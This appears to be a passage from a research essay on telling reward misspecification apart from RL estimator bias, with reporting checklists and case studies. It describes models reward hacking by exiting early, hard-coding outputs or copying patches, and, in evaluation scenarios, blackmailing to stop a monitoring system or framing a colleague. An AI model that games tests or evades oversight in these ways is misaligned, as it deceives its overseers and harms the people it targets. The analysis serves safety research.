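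A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. "To get a higher score, I should exit early" could express a final goal or a step towards finishing the job. A better experiment would keep the request and the visible tests the same, and vary only whether the documentation attributes the recorded reward to those tests or to a separate log file. An agent that tracks reward should change its behaviour when the documentation changes, while one that exits early out of habit or wants the tests to pass should not. Some agents might switch because they follow documentation, so the experiment should also include cases where the user asks for something that lowers the recorded reward.

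### A reporting list

The items below let a reader check the second and third claims.

| Item | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective, with discount, time limit, endings and penalties | Nobody can compute J without it | A paragraph |
| Exact loss, with every division and clipping rule | Small changes can alter the direction of the updates | An equation |
| Code | Programs can differ from the published formula | Days of preparation |
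| Updates per batch | Later updates use answers from an older policy | One number |
| Clipping rate, by direction | It shows which updates the program discards | Logging |
| Mismatch between the sampling and training software | The answers may come from a different policy | Logging |
| Intended-behaviour score, with an interval | It shows what the reward favours | Some hundreds of episodes |
| Predicted minus realised return, if there is a value function | It tests the value estimates | Little, with the same episodes |
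| Number of training runs, with every result | One run may be a fluke | A full run for each seed |
| One estimator swap | It tests whether the behaviour depends on the algorithm | Another set of runs, possibly small |
| A random-reward control | It reveals drift that no reward can explain | Another set of runs, possibly small |

Papers often omit even items that are easy to report, as Knox and colleagues found with driving rewards. PPO implementations often divide the loss by answer length, but the published formula doesn't, so writing only "we used PPO" leaves the loss ambiguous. Including the equation resolves this only if someone has checked it against the code.

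Even a clipping rate of 0.1% can matter, because it amounts to two tokens in an answer of 2,000, and those two might decide whether the model writes code. Papers should therefore report the rate separately for updates that would have raised a token's probability and updates that would have lowered it, along with the number of updates per batch.

The last three items require the most compute. If a paper on the terminal tasks for which Wei and colleagues gave compute figures already has five runs with its original estimator, five more with a replacement would add about 1,700 GPU-hours, and five with random rewards would add about another 1,700. Both sets of runs can use a smaller model to reduce compute, provided that it shows the behaviour under the original estimator.

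A random-reward control should match the real run as closely as possible. If the model succeeds on 5% of its answers, the random reward should also arrive 5% of the time. With 16 answers per prompt, about 56% of groups then contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers. Assigning rewards by a fair coin flip would give nearly every group both kinds and so lead to more updates. The control's objective should also have no drift penalty.

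### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language-model teams usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities, for example because they round numbers differently. The answers then come from a policy μ that differs slightly from the policy π in the loss, which biases an estimator that would be unbiased if the two policies were the same.

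Small differences between the two programs' log-probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose each token adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 tokens, the total difference has a standard deviation of 1, so the probabilities the programs assign to a whole answer commonly differ by a factor of 2.7.

Sampling settings can cause a larger and more regular mismatch. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes likely tokens more likely. Suppose that a prompt has two possible one-token answers, a good one with probability 0.1 that earns 1 and a bad one with probability 0.9 that earns 0. At a temperature of 0.8, the good answer appears only 6% of the time. If one parameter sets the log-odds and the program subtracts the mean reward, the average update is

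0.06 × 0.94 ≈ 0.057,

while the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A prompt whose two answers each have probability 0.5 gets exactly the right update. The error therefore differs between prompts and changes the direction of the overall update, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

A team can avoid this by declaring J for the policy at a temperature of 0.8 and using that policy's probabilities in the loss. It can correct for rounding differences by weighting each answer by π/μ, though this adds noise. The paper should report the average and largest per-token difference in log-probability between the sampler and the training program, and explain any correction. This takes little extra work, because the training program already computes π and the team only has to save the sampler's log-probabilities.

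A random-reward control would miss this fault, just as it misses the division by answer length.

### Noise in the tests and noise in the training

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* cites earlier complaints about irreproducible results in reinforcement learning, including Henderson and colleagues (2018), and documents similar weaknesses in tests of mathematical reasoning. The researchers evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

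They describe this variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range, because the score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The variation is still large enough to hide many reported improvements. When they retested models that had received reinforcement learning after distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), they found little or no statistically significant gain.

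Other choices matter about as much. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing a sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens moved them by up to 8. Running one model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. Published evaluations differ widely in these choices. Some draw one answer per problem and others draw 64, and the limit on answer length ranges from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

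The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluation runs. That reduces the noise in testing one trained model, but a claim about a reward or an algorithm also has to allow for differences between training runs. If those have a standard deviation of s₁, and repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of s₂, the average over m training runs with k tests each has a standard error of

√(s₁²/m + s₂²/(mk)).

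Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points between training runs (s₁) and 9 points between tests of the same model (s₂). Testing one trained model 64 times gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Testing five trained models four times each gives 3.4 points, with less than a third as many tests. Extra evaluation seeds also can't show whether the reward or the loss produced the result.

### Larger networks on flawed rewards

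*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) contains most of a scoring test, though not under that name. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards, which they call proxies, for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a "true" reward that stood for the designers' purpose. They varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and the drop was sudden in four of those five.

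In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy road. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because there were more cars on the main road and they no longer had to make room, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

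The large network's policy therefore earned more training reward but did worse at what the designers wanted. This is direct evidence that the reward ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, regardless of any bias in the training algorithm. The small network may not have merged as efficiently as possible, so a stricter comparison would train a large network on the true reward and score it on the training reward. The result would probably be the same in this task, since any merging car slows the traffic around it.

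Two of the paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence about the reward. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed roughly constant and its true reward fell. When the pandemic agent received better infection data, its true reward fell slightly and its proxy reward didn't clearly change. Giving similar proxy rewards to better and worse behaviour counts against the reward, but it doesn't explain why the agent moved to the worse behaviour. The algorithm may have caused the move, so a second estimator would be more useful here than in the ramp example.

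The four proxies that caused no drop may still be unsound, because the agents might have found a harmful way to exploit them at sizes that weren't tested. In Riverraid, where one proxy rewarded surviving with as little shooting as possible, some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. Fixing the simulator would remove that behaviour without changing the reward formula or the estimator. A paper should therefore describe the environment as precisely as it describes the reward.

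Whether the proxy reward in the insulin task is misspecified depends on whose purpose it should serve. The proxy measured medical risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. Pan and colleagues used prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment was safer but used enough insulin to cost more overall. The proxy is therefore misspecified for a patient who has to minimise costs, though the treatment may be good medicine for other patients.

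Pan and colleagues report using PPO for the traffic and pandemic tasks, soft actor-critic for insulin, and IMPALA, another actor-critic method, for Riverraid. They took most of the settings from existing programs. They used only one algorithm per task, so differences between tasks could be due to the algorithms. The paper doesn't give the losses, the discounts, or the number of training seeds for each network size. None of these gaps suggests that the results are an artefact. The claim that some of these rewards favour bad behaviour is still well supported. The broader claim, that more capable agents exploit such rewards more, relies more heavily on results from a single algorithm per task.

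### From wrong tests to wider misbehaviour

A harder case is when a paper blames training for behaviour that the reward never scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the checks ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. They trained with GRPO, usually for 24 updates, and in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end.

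They then put the models in unrelated scenarios where a model could, for example, blackmail somebody to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not.

The reward favours cheating by construction. A correct program fails an incorrect test, so honest work earns less than either trick, and no demonstration is needed to show this. But no training task offered an opportunity for blackmail, so two models that differ only in their willingness to blackmail have the same J. The claim about blackmail therefore has to be that learning to cheat changed the model more generally, and scoring blackmail under the training reward can't test that.

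Jose and Stastny's controls can distinguish estimator bias from a bad reward. They trained some models in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, which kept the algorithm the same but changed what earned reward. They did this with the ordinary model and with one first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Training on the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned responses in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to 0.9, so the fairest comparison excludes that scenario. On the remaining scenarios, the document-trained model's misalignment score was 0.298 before reinforcement learning, 0.432 after training with the loopholes and 0.334 after training without them. About 0.10 of the 0.13 increase therefore depends on the loopholes, which is evidence against GRPO alone being the cause.

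This comparison is fair only if the closed environment changes the model by a similar amount. If a problem has incorrect tests and no loopholes, every answer fails and GRPO makes no update. Measuring how far each model drifted from its starting point would show whether both received comparable amounts of training.

Another control changed only the prompt, keeping the reward and the algorithm the same. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine the wider misbehaviour. The prompt's effect may depend on the model or the set-up, since Jose and Stastny note that another group's replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

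The invented documents had the opposite effect, although they carried much the same message. Across all scenarios, the document-trained cheaters scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the ordinary cheaters between 0.25 and 0.36. The permutation test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with four runs of one kind and five of the other. Jose and Stastny correctly treat each training run as one observation in this test, and they warn that the narrower intervals in their main chart, which pool evaluation samples across runs, can understate the variation between runs.

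The estimator could still affect the size of the result. Jose and Stastny argue that every successful run gets about the same amount of practice at cheating, because GRPO stops updating once all the answers in a group cheat. How much practice a run gets before that point depends on the loss. When 15 of 16 answers cheat, the sum of the absolute advantages in the group is 48% of its maximum if the program divides by the standard deviation, and 23% if it doesn't. Without the division, a run might therefore get less practice, and perhaps become less misaligned, under the same reward.

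Repeating the runs with RLOO, with and without the loopholes, would test this. Each run takes only 24 updates, so this is practical. Until then, the experiment gives good evidence that exploitable tasks contribute to wider misalignment in this model under GRPO. Jose and Stastny caution that they used only one model and one environment.

### Developers' safeguards

Developers have started to describe how they keep reward hacking out of training. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives examples from tasks in which an agent has to repair a software project. In one, the agent installed a particular version of the package and inspected its source code. In another, agents downloaded a file or patch that already contained the repair. A copied repair passes the tests as an honest one does, and may do so more reliably, so the reward is at fault, as it was in the example of early exits.

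Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to search its environments for loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. This is a systematic way to score more candidates, but the result depends on how good the hack agent is, and a later model may find loopholes it missed. The search also covers only behaviour that raises the reward, so it can miss unwanted behaviour that an estimator promotes without any extra reward.

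On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data, tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. It calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes and described a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

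A penalty for cheating changes the training reward, so a safety case that relies on the penalty should include the intended-behaviour score under the new reward. Suppose an honest pass or an undetected cheat earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a detected cheat earns −1. If cheating works unless the grader catches it, and the grader catches a share c of attempts, cheating has an expected reward of 1 − 2c. An agent that solves 40% of problems honestly will earn more by cheating unless the grader catches more than 30% of attempts. On problems the agent solves honestly only 5% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 47.5%. Papers should therefore report the detection rate together with the honest success rate, broken down by difficulty.

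The unalterable transcripts could be used for diagnosis as well as security. If they also recorded each answer's reward, its token probabilities under the sampler, and the version of the model that wrote it, an investigator could later rescore the behaviour or replay a suspicious batch with another estimator. Recording this information during the run would take little effort, and it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

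### Objections

Nobody can repeat a frontier training run five times with two estimators, but most of the list doesn't require it. The team can score behaviours, compare gradients on saved batches and log the clipping rate during the one run it has. To swap estimators, it can fork the run from a checkpoint or use a smaller model. If the behaviour appears only at full scale, the swap may not be feasible. The team can still claim that the model misbehaved and, if the scores support it, that the reward favours the misbehaviour, but it should not claim that optimising such rewards generally produces it.

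Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. They can still report the clipping rate, the number of runs and the difference between two scores in standard deviations, since these reveal little about the method. An outside evaluator could inspect the loss and the code in confidence, then publish a short statement of whether the program matches the declared objective and which tests the evaluator ran. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, which is worse than seeing the code but better than relying on the company alone. If a company neither publishes the loss and the code nor allows an inspection, nobody outside can check its claim about the cause, and readers should give that claim less weight.

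Safety papers should report the cause of a dangerous behaviour, even though the behaviour is dangerous whatever caused it. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the developer should contain it before investigating why. But if the developer then rewrites the reward when the estimator was at fault, the behaviour may return in the next run. Other developers also need to know the cause to judge whether their own models are at risk. If the reward is at fault, anyone using a similar reward should be concerned, even if they use a different algorithm. If the fault is in a particular division or clipping rule, the risk extends to everyone who uses that loss, including those whose rewards are sound.
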